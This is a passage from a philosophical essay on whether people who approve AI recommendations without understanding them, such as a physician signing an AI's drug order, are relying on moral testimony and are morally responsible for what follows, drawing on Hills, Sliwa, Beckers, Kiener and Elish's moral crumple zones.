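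Robert Hopkins accepts that moral testimony can provide knowledge, but he thinks there is a norm against using it, because people must grasp for themselves why a moral claim is true. If he is correct, even an excellent record on moral questions wouldn't entitle an approver to rely on an AI's verdicts. Sarah McGrath argues that morally worthy action requires acting for the reasons that make the act right, and that someone's saying it is right is not one of those reasons. If she is correct and Hopkins is not, the approver can rely on the verdicts and loses only moral credit for the decision. Most patients would care more about getting a better drug than about whether their physician deserved moral credit for choosing it.

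Robert Howell accepts that someone who acts on moral testimony may do nothing wrong, but he worries about her character. He thinks virtue requires a person's judgments, feelings and other beliefs to fit together, and that a judgment based on testimony may not fit with the rest. Hills replies that the judgments of people who "just see" that something is right can be equally disconnected, and that a judgment taken from someone else can come to fit later.

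According to *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024), the philosopher Iskra Fileva raises another objection, that people have a duty to others to use their own moral reasoning. Those who always defer free-ride on everyone else's efforts and leave the mistakes of moral authorities unchallenged. This objection is stronger against deferring to an AI than against asking a friend. If thousands of physicians sign whatever the same system proposes, a flaw in its values affects all their patients, and none of the physicians is likely to catch it.

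### Sliwa's defence of moral advice

Sliwa argues in *In defense of moral testimony* that moral testimony is no more problematic than any other kind. In one of her examples, which Boyd reprints, Sam sees a child drowning in a lake but can't decide what to do, because saving the child would ruin his expensive new suit. He calls a friend, who tells him to save the child. Something is clearly wrong with Sam, but on Sliwa's view, as Hills summarises it, the trouble in such cases is that the person didn't already know the answer, and there is nothing wrong with asking. Other cases look odd because the question is so controversial that nobody is a reliable source, or because the person asking wants to avoid responsibility or never to decide anything for herself.

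Both of those last explanations can apply to approvers. Who should get the last bed in intensive care is controversial, so on Sliwa's view nobody should simply take an AI's word for it. And an approver who welcomes the AI's verdict because she would rather not decide has one of the motives Sliwa finds questionable.

Sliwa also disagrees with Hills about what moral understanding is. In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, she argues that it is the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's list is too narrow, partly because it can't account for the importance of first-hand experience. For example, a nurse who was once a patient may know immediately that a remark was humiliating but explain it badly. Hills would have to say that the nurse's understanding is limited, while Sliwa could call it excellent. Sliwa's view helps approvers who know more than they can put into words.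 It helps much less if a physician can tell right orders from wrong ones only while the AI is running, because she then has access to moral knowledge, but it's doubtful that the ability is hers.

The disagreement is smaller in practice than it looks. Sliwa quotes an earlier article by Hills, *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), as saying that it is "unacceptable" for mature adults to refuse to think about moral questions for themselves. Four years later, Hills wrote that some people would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do, much as an intemperate person shouldn't always try to stop at one glass of wine. According to a philosophy blog post, *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), testimony yields mere knowledge at best, but there is no reason to think that people would do better to disregard it when it is reliable. That seems right for the physician. If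 the AI's word is her best guide, ignoring it wouldn't improve her understanding and might harm the patient.

### Testimony that helps people understand

Boyd agrees that moral worth requires understanding but thinks that testimony can sometimes provide it. In one example, Sascha believes it is wrong to eat intelligent creatures because their lives are worth more than his pleasure. When he orders cuttlefish, his sister tells him, "You shouldn't eat cuttlefish, they're really smart." He then understands why he shouldn't eat them, because he already grasps how an animal's intelligence matters to whether he should eat it. Boyd calls testimony cooperative when the listener relies significantly on what he already grasps, and predominantly deferential when he relies on it only a little. Boyd leaves open whether the predominantly deferential kind is objectionable.

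In version one of the hospital case, the colleague can say, "Don't give him C, it's lethal for his blood type," and the physician can work out the rest. An AI could print the same sentence, and it would help her just as much if it was true. But a false explanation might fit just as well with what she already believes. Cooperative testimony also depends on continued trust. Boyd gives the example of a girl who learns from her mother that hitting her brother is as wrong as hitting her sister, and says the girl would lose this understanding if she stopped trusting her mother's moral advice.

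### Facts and values in one recommendation

A bare recommendation of B depends on the system's values as well as on the risk, as the earlier arithmetic showed. If relief and a cure keep their earlier values, a system that scores a death as −*D* will prefer B to the safe drug whenever the risk of death is below 40/(*D* + 100).

| How the system scores a death | Highest risk at which it still recommends B |
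|---|---|
| −100 | 20% |
| −1000 | 3.6% |
| −100,000 | 0.04% |

If the physician doesn't know how the system scores a death, its recommendation might mean that the risk is nearly one in five or that it is less than one in 2,500. She can't defer to the system on the facts and keep the moral question for herself, because she can't tell from the recommendation what the risk is.

Hills describes deference as a case where your own moral judgment is "formed and sustained purely by someone else's". If the physician believes the order is right, she has made a moral judgment in this weak sense. If she signs without any opinion on whether it is right, she hasn't made even that judgment. Either way, she hasn't judged how much risk of death is worth taking to cure a rash, which is the main moral question in the case. She may have thought carefully about whether the hospital should use the system on patients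 like this one, but that is a moral judgment about the system rather than the order.

Version three doesn't necessarily make things worse, because the AI's record can still show how risky its recommendations are. If the physician learns that the risk of death is 1% and decides that this is too high for her patient, she has made a moral judgment of her own. She can understand why the risk is too high even though she can't explain why the drug works.

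Suppose an AI system ranks two patients for the last intensive-care bed. No later event will show whether the decision was fair. If a colleague understands why one patient should go first, a physician who takes his word lacks moral understanding, but the colleague has it and could explain the decision to the family. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Responsibility*, Hills considers whether people who trust moral testimony can pass requests for justification on to the speaker. If no human understands the decision, the physician has no human to pass those requests on to.

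Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, argues that many artificial systems themselves rely on moral deference. If so, the physician is deferring to a system that defers to the people whose values went into it, and those people never considered these two patients. It seems that nobody has made a moral judgment about who should get the bed, even though a physician signed the order. Someone who thinks AI systems can make moral judgments would disagree. Gudmunsen thinks artificial moral agents are possible in principle, but that none exist yet.

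Sliwa's defence doesn't help much here, because trusting any testimony is a bad idea without some reason to think the source is reliable. The hospital could compare the system's rankings with those of thoughtful people, but only in cases people can judge. If no one can understand the system's reasons in this case, its agreement with people in easier cases is weak evidence that it's right.

### How much weight an authority's word should get

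Philosophers also disagree about how much weight an authority's word should get on ordinary factual questions. Preemptionists think it should replace your own reasons, because if someone is reliably better than you at answering a question, mixing your opinion with theirs will only make you less accurate. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, finds this view tempting for AI systems but rejects it. An AI may have missed something the user knows, and its impressive record may lead her to assume that it hasn't. It doesn't hesitate or express doubts that would warn her of a mistake. If it also gives no reasons, a user who discards her own has none left.

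Lange prefers a "total evidence" view, on which an AI's output joins the user's own reasons as further evidence. In his version, she should defer to a system with demonstrated reliability unless:

- the question lies outside the domain in which it has proved reliable
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors
- a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees
- she has independent reasons that the AI plausibly didn't consider

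If the physician has no reason of her own to prefer B or C, she should accept the AI's estimate on both views. The views differ once she notices something relevant. Suppose the AI is right 99 times in 100 and has recommended B, but the patient has discoloured nails, which are four times as common among patients cured by C as among those cured by B. If the AI's estimate didn't account for the nails, and they are unrelated to its usual errors, the odds in favour of B fall from 99:1 to 99:4, a probability of about 96.1%. With a death scored at −1000, B needed a probability of 96.4% to beat the safe drug, A, so the physician should now prescribe A. A preemptionist would tell her to ignore the nails and use the AI's 99%.

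But if the AI had already taken the nails into account, she would be counting the same evidence twice, and the preemptionist would be right. So she needs to know what information the AI had, which is often much easier to find out than how the AI used it. Even in version three, the hospital could give her a list of the system's inputs, and if nails weren't on it, she would have a good reason to depart from the recommendation.

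Lange's account is about what to believe, and he doesn't apply it to moral questions, but his first exception is relevant to them. A hospital that has tested whether an AI picks the right drug hasn't tested whether it judges correctly how bad a death is, so the physician shouldn't defer to it about that. Lange also concedes that few current systems will easily meet his requirements even on factual questions, though some narrow medical imaging systems come close.

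### Three experiments on AI moral advice

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (2026), Landes, Francis and Everett investigated whether people who follow an AI's moral advice are responding to its reasons or just deferring. They ran three studies in the UK using everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has agreed to sell a laptop to their uncle for $200, then learns it could sell for $300 online. Participants rated what the person should do on a 100-point slider from the selfish option to the altruistic one. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote the advice.

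In the first study, 189 participants read advice on six dilemmas, supposedly from either ChatGPT or a man with a PhD in philosophy. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read altruistic advice. The supposed author made no detectable difference, although participants rated the human adviser as more reliable.

In the second study, 490 participants answered a dilemma, then asked a system called AdviceAI their own questions. The researchers had instructed it to give either useful or useless advice. For example, the useless version suggested daily interpretive dance sessions and potted plants to someone whose teammates weren't doing their share of the work. Participants then saw AdviceAI's advice on the original dilemma and answered it again. The advice shifted their answers, and selfish advice shifted them more. The researchers found no evidence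 that the effect depended on whether AdviceAI's earlier advice had been useful.

In the third study, AdviceAI gave 663 participants selfish advice with good reasons, no reasons, or absurd ones (for example, that the laptop might become sentient and feel underappreciated). The version without reasons restated the dilemma after the recommendation, yet still moved answers about 7 points towards the selfish option. Good reasons were no more persuasive. Absurd reasons moved answers about 7 points the other way, a result the researchers hadn't predicted and treat cautiously. They conclude that people defer to individual pieces of AI moral advice, provided the advice "seems good enough".

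That is plausible, but there are other explanations. The good reasons for selling the laptop online were mostly that an extra $100 is useful. Participants already knew that, so it isn't surprising that the reasons added little. Some people may have reconsidered after seeing the recommendation and found reasons of their own, which wouldn't be deference. The third study also had no group that answered twice without advice, so it is hard to know how much answers would have changed anyway. Participants largely said that the AI hadn't affected their answers, which should worry anyone who relies on approvers to report their own deference.

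Checking whether advice seems good enough protects people only from mistakes they know enough to recognise. The participants could reject the absurd advice because they understood laptops and promises. A physician would also notice if an AI's explanation involved a sentient pill, but in version three she couldn't tell a false explanation about enzymes from a true one.

### Artificial moral advisors

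Some philosophers want to build AI systems specifically to give moral advice. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai distinguish systems that act as authorities from systems that inspire people to think for themselves. The difference is like that between telling a friend that it's raining and pointing out of the window so that she can see for herself. They assess three kinds of proposal:

- An exhaustive advisor makes the moral decision, and the user follows it. One supporter, Eric Dietrich, thinks machines could become so much better at moral reasoning that they should eventually take over from humans.
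- An auxiliary advisor starts from values that the user has chosen, recommends actions that fit them, and warns her about biases and other things that might distort her judgment.
- A Socratic advisor questions the user about her reasons, so that she has to reach her own conclusion.

According to the paper, people who lost an exhaustive advisor would be no better at moral judgment than before they used it, and might be worse for lack of practice. Auxiliary advisors have the same problem, because users may feel their moral work is done once they have entered their values. The paper therefore favours the Socratic kind, which Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed.

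But Landes, Voinea and Uszkai are mainly interested in improving people's moral motivation, whereas an approver has to judge a particular order. For that purpose the auxiliary advisor is better than they suggest. If the physician enters her own values, the recommendation no longer depends on a stranger's view of how bad a patient's death is. She could still enter −1000 for a death without realising that she had agreed to let up to about one in 28 patients die of treatment for a rash. A Socratic advisor could ask her whether she meant that. It couldn't teach her why B is the cure if nobody knows. Its questions would also take time, and a physician with forty orders waiting might answer them as carelessly as she would have signed the orders.

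## Whether a person who approves without understanding is responsible

Suppose the physician signs the order for drug B, the AI has picked the wrong drug, and the patient dies. Whether she was right to sign depends on the odds and the stakes. Even if she was wrong to sign, she may not be responsible for the patient's death, because she may have a good excuse.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually give two conditions for being morally responsible for an act. The control condition is that the person acted freely enough. A physician who signs at gunpoint fails it. The epistemic condition is that the person was sufficiently aware of what she was doing, including its consequences and moral significance. A physician who gives poison from a mislabelled bottle fails this condition.

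Both conditions go back to book III, chapter 1 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Aristotle says that we praise and blame people for what they do voluntarily, and that an act is involuntary if it results from force or ignorance. The ignorance has to concern the particular circumstances, such as what the person is doing, to whom, and with what. One of his examples is someone who gives a man a drink to save his life and kills him instead. Aristotle did not excuse people who are ignorant of how they ought to act, because he thought such ignorance makes people bad.

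In Book III, chapter 5 of the Nicomachean Ethics, Aristotle says that lawmakers punish people even for their ignorance if they seem responsible for it, and double the penalty for offenders who were drunk. This is an early case of tracing back, or blaming a person for an act done in ignorance because their own earlier fault caused the ignorance.

Unlike the man with the drink, who thought it was safe, the physician knew that B might be lethal.

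### What an approver has to be aware of

In the encyclopedia's example, John presses a wall button and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing. She falls and breaks her arm. It seems John is to blame only if he is aware of what he is doing, its moral significance, its possible consequences, and some alternative. If he thinks the button is a light switch, he doesn't know that he is starting a treadmill, let alone that this could hurt Mary.

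The hospital manager who accepts a software update without knowing what it does is like John with his light switch. If the update disables the monitors on a ward, she disables them without knowing it. The physician, by contrast, knows that she is ordering drug B, that it could kill the patient, and that she could order drug A instead.

Philosophers disagree about what awareness of moral significance involves. Some think the person must believe that her act is wrong. Others, including Elizabeth Harman, think she only has to be aware of the facts that make it wrong, even if she concludes that it is permissible. Suppose the physician thinks that B has a 3% chance of killing a patient who has a rash, but believes that signing is permissible because the hospital encourages doctors to follow the AI. She doesn't believe she is doing wrong, but she is aware of the fact that makes signing wrong. I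 expect many approvers are in this position, since institutions rarely ask people to approve something while telling them that approving it is wrong.

On both views, a loan officer who approves a refusal without knowing that the system based it on the applicant's race isn't directly to blame, because she believes neither that the refusal is wrong nor that race had anything to do with it.

Whether an approver is responsible also depends on how specific her beliefs about the consequences have to be. Some philosophers think John is responsible for Mary's broken arm only if he realised that she might break it, while others think it's enough if he realised that someone might get hurt. Almost every approver would meet the weaker requirement, since everybody knows that software updates sometimes do harm, but one who can't tell what an update does would hardly ever meet the stricter one. A middle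 position seems more plausible, on which she must be aware of a risk serious enough that a reasonable person would look into it.

A physician's beliefs don't have to amount to knowledge for her to be to blame. Gideon Rosen imagines a man, Dorfman, who kills his wife with arsenic bought from a chemist notorious for selling would-be poisoners sugar instead. Dorfman had poor grounds for believing that it was arsenic, but he is obviously to blame. Likewise, a physician who believes on flimsy grounds that B is lethal, and signs anyway, can't excuse herself by saying that she didn't really know.

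Capacitarians think people can be to blame for things they weren't aware of at all, provided they could have been. Rudy (2017) defends a view of this kind in *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, the view requires that the person had the capacity and a fair opportunity to notice the relevant fact, and should have noticed it. One example is a pilot who takes off without noticing that the gust lock, which holds the control surfaces still while the plane is on the ground, is engaged.

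A physician who approves a treatment recommended by an AI, overlooking an allergy recorded in the patient's file, had the capacity to notice the danger. She lacked that capacity if the file mentions no allergy and nobody could have discovered from the AI's calculations that the treatment was dangerous. A programmer who approves an AI's shell commands may be able to understand each one but have no fair opportunity to do so because the requests arrive too quickly.

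### Beckers's definition

In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers (2023) formally defines responsibility for an outcome. He assumes that the agent controls her action, and adds a causal condition and an epistemic condition.

He states both in terms of causal models, in which variables stand for events and equations specify how each event depends on others. Roughly, an act causes an outcome if it is a necessary part of a set of actual facts that together guarantee the outcome, and if some alternative act would not have led to the outcome by the same route. If B kills the patient, ordering it meets this condition, because the order and the drug's effect on his body together guarantee his death, and ordering the safe drug would not have killed him.

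The epistemic condition depends on the probabilities that the agent herself assigned before she acted. She meets it if there was an alternative for which one of these is true:

- She thought the outcome less likely than it was given what she actually did.
- She thought the outcome equally likely, but thought her act less likely to be a cause of it.

The table applies the definition to a physician who orders drug B instead of drug A. The figures are her own estimates of the probability of death. I have assumed that drug A is a weaker treatment for a dangerous infection.

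| Situation | Death if she orders B | Death if she orders A | Responsible if B kills him? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rash, AI right 99 times in 100 | 1% | 0% | Yes |
| Rash, no AI, so she guesses | 50% | 0% | Yes |
| Fast-moving infection, AI right 99 times in 100 | 1% | 30% | No |
| Rash, she is certain that the AI is right | 0% | 0% | No |

The physician can meet the condition without knowing why the AI chose B, so the results are the same in all three versions of the hospital case as long as the probabilities she assigns are the same. Beckers also defines degrees of responsibility, which depend on how much the act raised the probability of the outcome, and the probability of causing it, compared with the best alternative. On this measure, the physician who guesses is fifty times as responsible for the death as the one who follows the AI.

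Beckers treats responsibility as necessary for blame but not sufficient. Even if the physician is responsible for the death of a patient with a rash, she may not be to blame, for example if the patient knew about the 1% risk and insisted on B.

The second part of the epistemic condition covers people who say the outcome would have happened anyway. Beckers imagines a member of a ten-person firing squad who knows the victim will die whether or not he shoots. He is still responsible, because he could have avoided being a cause of the death without making the death more likely. Similarly, a physician who signs for B can't escape responsibility by pointing out that a colleague would have signed if she had refused.

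The last row of the table is a problem, though, because a physician who trusts the AI blindly counts as not responsible, while a colleague who knows that it sometimes fails counts as responsible for the same order. We could fix this by using the probabilities that a reasonable person would have assigned, as Mason did for the evidence-relative ought. Or we could keep Beckers's definition and ask whether the physician is to blame for trusting the AI so much.

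### The regress argument

Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen have argued that people who do wrong in ignorance are hardly ever to blame. Suppose the hospital sent out a memo warning that the AI often makes mistakes about patients with a certain blood type. The physician deleted it unread, and later signed for B in the honest belief that the AI couldn't be wrong. The argument goes like this:

1. She didn't realise that signing was wrong, so she is to blame for it only if she is to blame for not realising.
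2. Nobody can decide at will what to believe, so she is to blame for her ignorance only if she is to blame for something she did earlier that caused it. Holly Smith calls this a "benighting act". Here, it was deleting the memo.
3. The same rule applies to deleting the memo. If she didn't realise that this was wrong, she is to blame for it only if she is to blame for *that* ignorance.
4. We then have to look for a still earlier act, such as skipping the training session on why the memos matter, and ask the same question about it.
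5. The search can end in blame only if we find something that she did while consciously believing it was wrong.

Philosophers call this last kind of act "clear-eyed akrasia". Zimmerman and Neil Levy think people rarely make themselves ignorant in this way, so blame for ignorant wrongdoing is rarely justified. Rosen thinks we can hardly ever tell whether someone has done so. Someone who believes she ought to read a memo may gradually persuade herself that it isn't worth reading, so that by the time she deletes it, she no longer believes deleting it is wrong. She then shows ordinary weakness of will, which is hard to distinguish from clear-eyed akrasia, even for her.

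Rosen extends the argument to ignorance about morality. On his view, if the German policemen who shot Jewish women and children at Józefów in 1942 didn't know it was wrong, they were to blame for the shootings only if they were to blame for not knowing. Many people, like Aristotle, would sooner reject one of the premises than accept this conclusion.

One way to resist the argument is to require less awareness for blame. Ishtiyaque Haji gives the example of Tara, who drinks a third gin and tonic. She knows she shouldn't but isn't thinking about it, and Haji thinks she can still be to blame. Philip Robichaud argues that a weaker belief than "this is wrong" can be enough. A driver who thinks only that it would be good to check his brake lights, and doesn't, can still be to blame if they fail and cause a fatal accident. Levy objects that when someone's reasons don't clearly favour one option,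 trivial features of his surroundings can determine what he does, so we can't reasonably expect him to choose correctly.

Capacitarians deny that the blame has to trace back to an earlier act, but they disagree about where the argument goes wrong. Randolph Clarke rejects the first step because he thinks the person's ignorance only has to be faulty, not blameworthy. Rudy accepts the first step but rejects the second, because he thinks people have direct control over their ignorance if they are able to notice what they are missing. Capacitarians point to cases like that of Frank, who burns down a house because he forgot to turn off the stove. He had never forgotten it before and had no reason to think he should be more careful. Many people still think he is to blame, even though the blame can't be traced to an earlier fault.

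FitzPatrick (2008), in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, replies that ignorance can be culpable even if the person has never knowingly acted against her better judgment. She is to blame for her ignorance if we could reasonably have expected her to avoid or correct it, given her abilities and opportunities, and she failed to do so because she was lazy, arrogant, overconfident or incurious. On this view, the physician can be culpable even if she didn't think deleting the memo was wrong. She had time to read it and was able to understand it, but she didn't bother because she was too sure of the AI.

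Levy answers that we can reasonably expect people to do only what they could do by explicit reasoning, and people can't reason from considerations they aren't aware of. An overconfident physician doesn't see herself as overconfident, but she knows that hospitals send safety warnings for a reason, and she could have concluded from this that she should read the memo. FitzPatrick's view therefore seems right for many approvers. On his view, some are still blameless, because we can't always reasonably expect people to correct their ignorance. If the memo was one of two hundred that week, it's hard to call the physician lazy for missing it.

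### Approvers who know that they don't understand

In the original hospital case, the physician knows that she can't follow the AI's reasoning and that it might be wrong, so much of the regress argument doesn't apply to her. Others might blame her for at least three things: taking the risk, choosing to stay ignorant, and agreeing to be the approver at all.

Alexander Guerrero defends a principle called "Don't Know, Don't Kill". If someone knows that she doesn't know whether a living thing has significant moral status, she is to blame for killing it unless she believes that something of great moral importance compels her to. His main example is eating meat. The physician knows that her patient matters morally, so her uncertainty is of a different kind, but Guerrero thinks that other kinds of moral recklessness can also be blameworthy. She is compelled to expose a patient to a serious risk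 of death if he has a fast-moving infection and B is his best chance, but not if he has a rash and there is a safe drug.

This complaint is about as strong in version three of the hospital case as in version one, if the risk is the same and the physician knows what it is. It also applies if the patient recovers, because taking an indefensible risk is blameworthy whatever the outcome. Beckers says something similar about an assassin whose bullet misses because another assassin's bullet has already killed the victim. The slower assassin isn't responsible for the death, but his act is still blameworthy.

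The three versions matter much more for wilful ignorance. In version one, the physician could ask her colleague. If she avoids him because she suspects he will talk her out of signing, her ignorance is no excuse. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that a defendant is wilfully blind only if he believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately avoids learning of it. A physician who doesn't ask because she is busy and thinks the AI is probably right wouldn't meet that test. She could still be to blame on FitzPatrick's view if asking would have taken her two minutes.

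In version two, the physician is to blame for not asking specialists to investigate, but only if the patient could safely have waited. If the hospital has the specialists but won't pay for their time, its managers, not the physician, are choosing to stay ignorant.

In version three, nobody can be wilfully ignorant of the AI's grounds, since no amount of effort would reveal them. But the physician can still choose not to learn things she could easily find out, such as how often the AI has been wrong about similar patients, which facts it receives, and how it scores a death. The managers who bought the system can also be to blame if they chose it over an understandable one because they preferred not to know how it worked.

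The complaint that she shouldn't have agreed to be the approver is a case of tracing back. A surgeon who accepts an operation she isn't trained for may be to blame for accepting it, even if she does her best once it begins. In version one, the physician may be to blame for taking a job that her colleague could have done properly. In version three, nobody could have done it better, so it makes little sense to say she should have stepped aside. The complaint could only be that the hospital should not have used the system, or that she let patients believe her signature meant she had judged the choice between B and C herself. A junior doctor who would have lost her job by refusing had much less freedom than the hospital's managers, so she is less to blame for accepting the role.

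*Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) offers a way to think about the people who set up such roles. It defines someone as responsible for a bad outcome if she could have guaranteed that it wouldn't happen, whatever the people acting after her did. Suppose two factories each have 20 kg of a pollutant, and 15 kg is enough to kill all the fish in a river. Factory A dumps its pollutant, and then factory B does the same. A couldn't have guaranteed that the fish would survive, because B might have killed them anyway, and B couldn't have saved them, because A had already dumped enough to kill them. So neither is responsible for their deaths. But if A had held back, B could have saved the fish and would have been responsible if they died. Jiang and Naumov therefore call A "second-order" responsible, meaning responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible for the deaths.

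Their less formal example is a conference paper that nobody reviews because the chair never assigned it. Hospital managers are in the chair's position if they could have given the physician access to someone who understood the AI's grounds and didn't. In version three they had no such option, though they could still have chosen not to use the system.

Jiang and Naumov also prove that when a fixed number of agents each act once, in a known order, at least one of them is always responsible at some level. But in their models the outcome depends only on what the agents choose. In the hospital case it also depends on how the patient's body reacts to B, which nobody can find out in advance. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that someone is responsible for his death.

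### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody can be responsible for some of the harm that learning machines do. We normally hold a machine's operator responsible, or its manufacturer if it was faulty, because we assume that they could know and control what it would do. But a machine that learns may act on rules that no programmer wrote and that change as it operates, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict its behaviour. Matthias thought that society must either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas about responsibility can't close.

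A physician who approves an order for drug B without understanding it controls only whether to follow the AI. She can't refuse only the bad orders, because she can't tell which ones they are. Refusing every order would protect her patients from the AI's mistakes but also deprive them of its benefits. She can be responsible for taking a 1% risk, but it's much harder to see how she could be responsible for failing to notice that the order was wrong for this patient.

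However, not every death of this kind creates a responsibility gap. A gap exists only when nobody is responsible but somebody ought to be. If B was the best treatment for a dangerous infection, the patient consented, and everybody involved took proper care, his death seems no different from other deaths after reasonable treatment, for which nobody is to blame.

The loan refusal is a better example of a gap in responsibility. If the system refused the applicant because of his race, he was wronged, and we would expect somebody to be responsible. But the loan officer didn't know and couldn't have found out, and the developers may have tested the system for bias as thoroughly as anyone could.

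### Kiener's strict answerability

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that there are too many responsible people in such cases rather than too few. By responsibility he means answerability. Someone is answerable if others can intelligibly ask for her reasons for what she did, and often she also owes them an answer. On his view, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. He calls this answerability strict because it doesn't require fault.

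Kiener's main example comes from Bernard Williams. A lorry driver runs over a child, although he was driving carefully and couldn't have prevented it. The driver isn't to blame, but it would be appalling if he shrugged and said it had nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks the driver owes the child's parents an explanation of what happened, an assurance that he was driving carefully, and some acknowledgement of his part in it.

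To explain why, Kiener draws on the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that if you don't do something you have a reason to do, the reason remains and you should do the next best thing. For example, if you promised to take your children to the beach today and couldn't, you should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. The driver had an obligation to guard against accidents. Now that one has happened, answering to the parents is part of the next best thing.

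When an AI system does harm, many people usually meet Kiener's conditions. In one of his examples, Carol designs a self-driving car's software to speed up in clear conditions, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for clear weather. Dan, the owner, fits fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well on wet roads. The car crashes one foggy day, and neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Kiener thinks Carol and Dan must both answer for it, along with any testers, regulators or designers who contributed. Dan is no less answerable because Carol is answerable too. In the hospital case, the physician, the managers who bought the system and the engineers who built it would all owe the patient's family an answer.

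David Shoemaker would deny that the lorry driver is answerable. He thinks answerability requires an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what one did, and the driver couldn't have foreseen the accident. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) reply that the driver had an earlier opportunity, when he could have taken precautions against accidents in general. This reply works well for the managers, who had months to test the system, but less well for an approver who joined the hospital yesterday and had no say in its precautions, although she could still have refused to sign.

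### What an answer can supply

Some philosophers will object that Kiener is answering a different question. People who worry about responsibility gaps usually want to know who is to blame, and the example of an innocent lorry driver doesn't seem to help with that. Kiener replies that if everyone involved already owes the victims an answer, his critics must explain why we also need blame. He does not rule out blame, since the answers may reveal that someone was at fault, but he thinks we shouldn't look for it otherwise.

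This reply is fairly convincing in the case of the patient who dies. His family may want to know whether anyone was careless, whether he knew the risk, and whether the hospital will change anything. The physician and the managers can answer those questions even in version three. The physician can say that B had cured 99 of 100 similar patients, that the safer drug would probably have failed, and that he agreed to take B. If the evidence supports that, it would be unfair to demand that someone also be to blame.

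The applicant who was refused a loan needs a different kind of answer, because he wants to know why the bank refused *him*. In version three of his case, the loan officer can explain why the bank uses the system, but not whether his race made a difference. Baum and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which an AI secretary declines so many meetings that a student loses contact with her supervisor. They say the student is still entitled to an answer even if the supervisor can't reconstruct how the system reached its decisions. That seems right, but being entitled to an answer is not much use if nobody can give one. The supervisor can at least apologise and arrange a meeting, and the bank can apologise and have a person reconsider the application.

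Kiener has found people who must answer, and in the hospital case that may be all that was missing. In the loan case, he has shown who owes the applicant an explanation, but not how any of them could provide it. Baum and colleagues say that strict answerability closes the gap only with respect to accountability, and leaves open who should pay for the harm.

Kiener also admits that with so many answerable people, it isn't practical to demand an answer from all of them, and picking out a few would be arbitrary and unfair. In practice, the person who signed the order is the easiest to pick.

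### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how a person with little control over an automated system can take the blame when it fails. Elish calls this person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Taking the blame protects the system, and the company behind it, from criticism.

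One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. A relief valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to think it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators then made things worse by cutting back the emergency cooling, and much of the early blame fell on them. They made mistakes partly because the control room's designers had given them misleading information.

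The person in the crumple zone is sometimes at fault. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber's safety practices. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was at fault because she could have seen Herzberg if she had been watching the road. The physician in version three, however, would not find an error in the AI's recommendation even by examining it carefully.

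When nobody meets the conditions for blame, people may make one of two opposite mistakes. They may conclude that nobody is responsible, which is a responsibility gap, or they may blame someone who doesn't meet the conditions, which is a moral crumple zone. A hospital worried about a responsibility gap can easily create a moral crumple zone by requiring a signature on every order, because the signature makes it look as though the signer was in control. Beckers's definition could encourage this mistake if an institution applied it to approvers, because he assumes that the agent had control over her action. That assumption is reasonable for the AI systems he mainly has in mind, but when a person approves what she can't understand, whether she had control is often what is in dispute.

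Strict answerability could reduce the crumple zone problem or make it worse. If everyone accepted that the physician can owe the family an explanation without being to blame, she could speak honestly about what happened. But the family's lawyer, or her employer, might treat her explanation as a confession. She would have good reason to say as little as possible, and the family would not get the explanation that Kiener thinks they are owed.

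Kiener suggests that singling someone out is less unfair if that person volunteers. He and David Enoch have each argued that a person can take responsibility for something by declaring that she does. Critics usually object that nobody can create responsibility out of nothing. Kiener replies that the volunteers were already answerable, and that by coming forward they permit others to hold them in particular to account. For example, the director of the hospital could announce, before anyone uses the AI, that she will answer to patients' families for its mistakes. This works only if the volunteer is free to refuse. A contract stating that a junior physician "takes responsibility" for every order she signs just formalizes her role as a crumple zone, the person blamed for failures she had little control over.

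## What AI ethics frameworks ask of the person who approves

Lawmakers often respond to AI by putting a human in charge of it, but it's less clear what that person is meant to achieve. In *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* (automated decision-making), Goldenfein (2026) notes that scholars have proposed that the person could improve the system's performance, preserve the value of having a human act, or give people someone to hold responsible. Goldenfein finds the case for each of these aims difficult to demonstrate.

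What the approver has to understand depends on the purpose of her approval. A physician who only has to catch dangerous orders may get by with the AI's record and the patient's file, but one who has to tell the patient why he is getting drug B needs the reasons for it. Some frameworks concern how a system works in general, others what its output means, and a few why it produced that output. They also differ on whether the person who understands has to be the approver, the person affected, or anyone at all. Hardly any require the approver to understand why the decision is right.

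### Explicability

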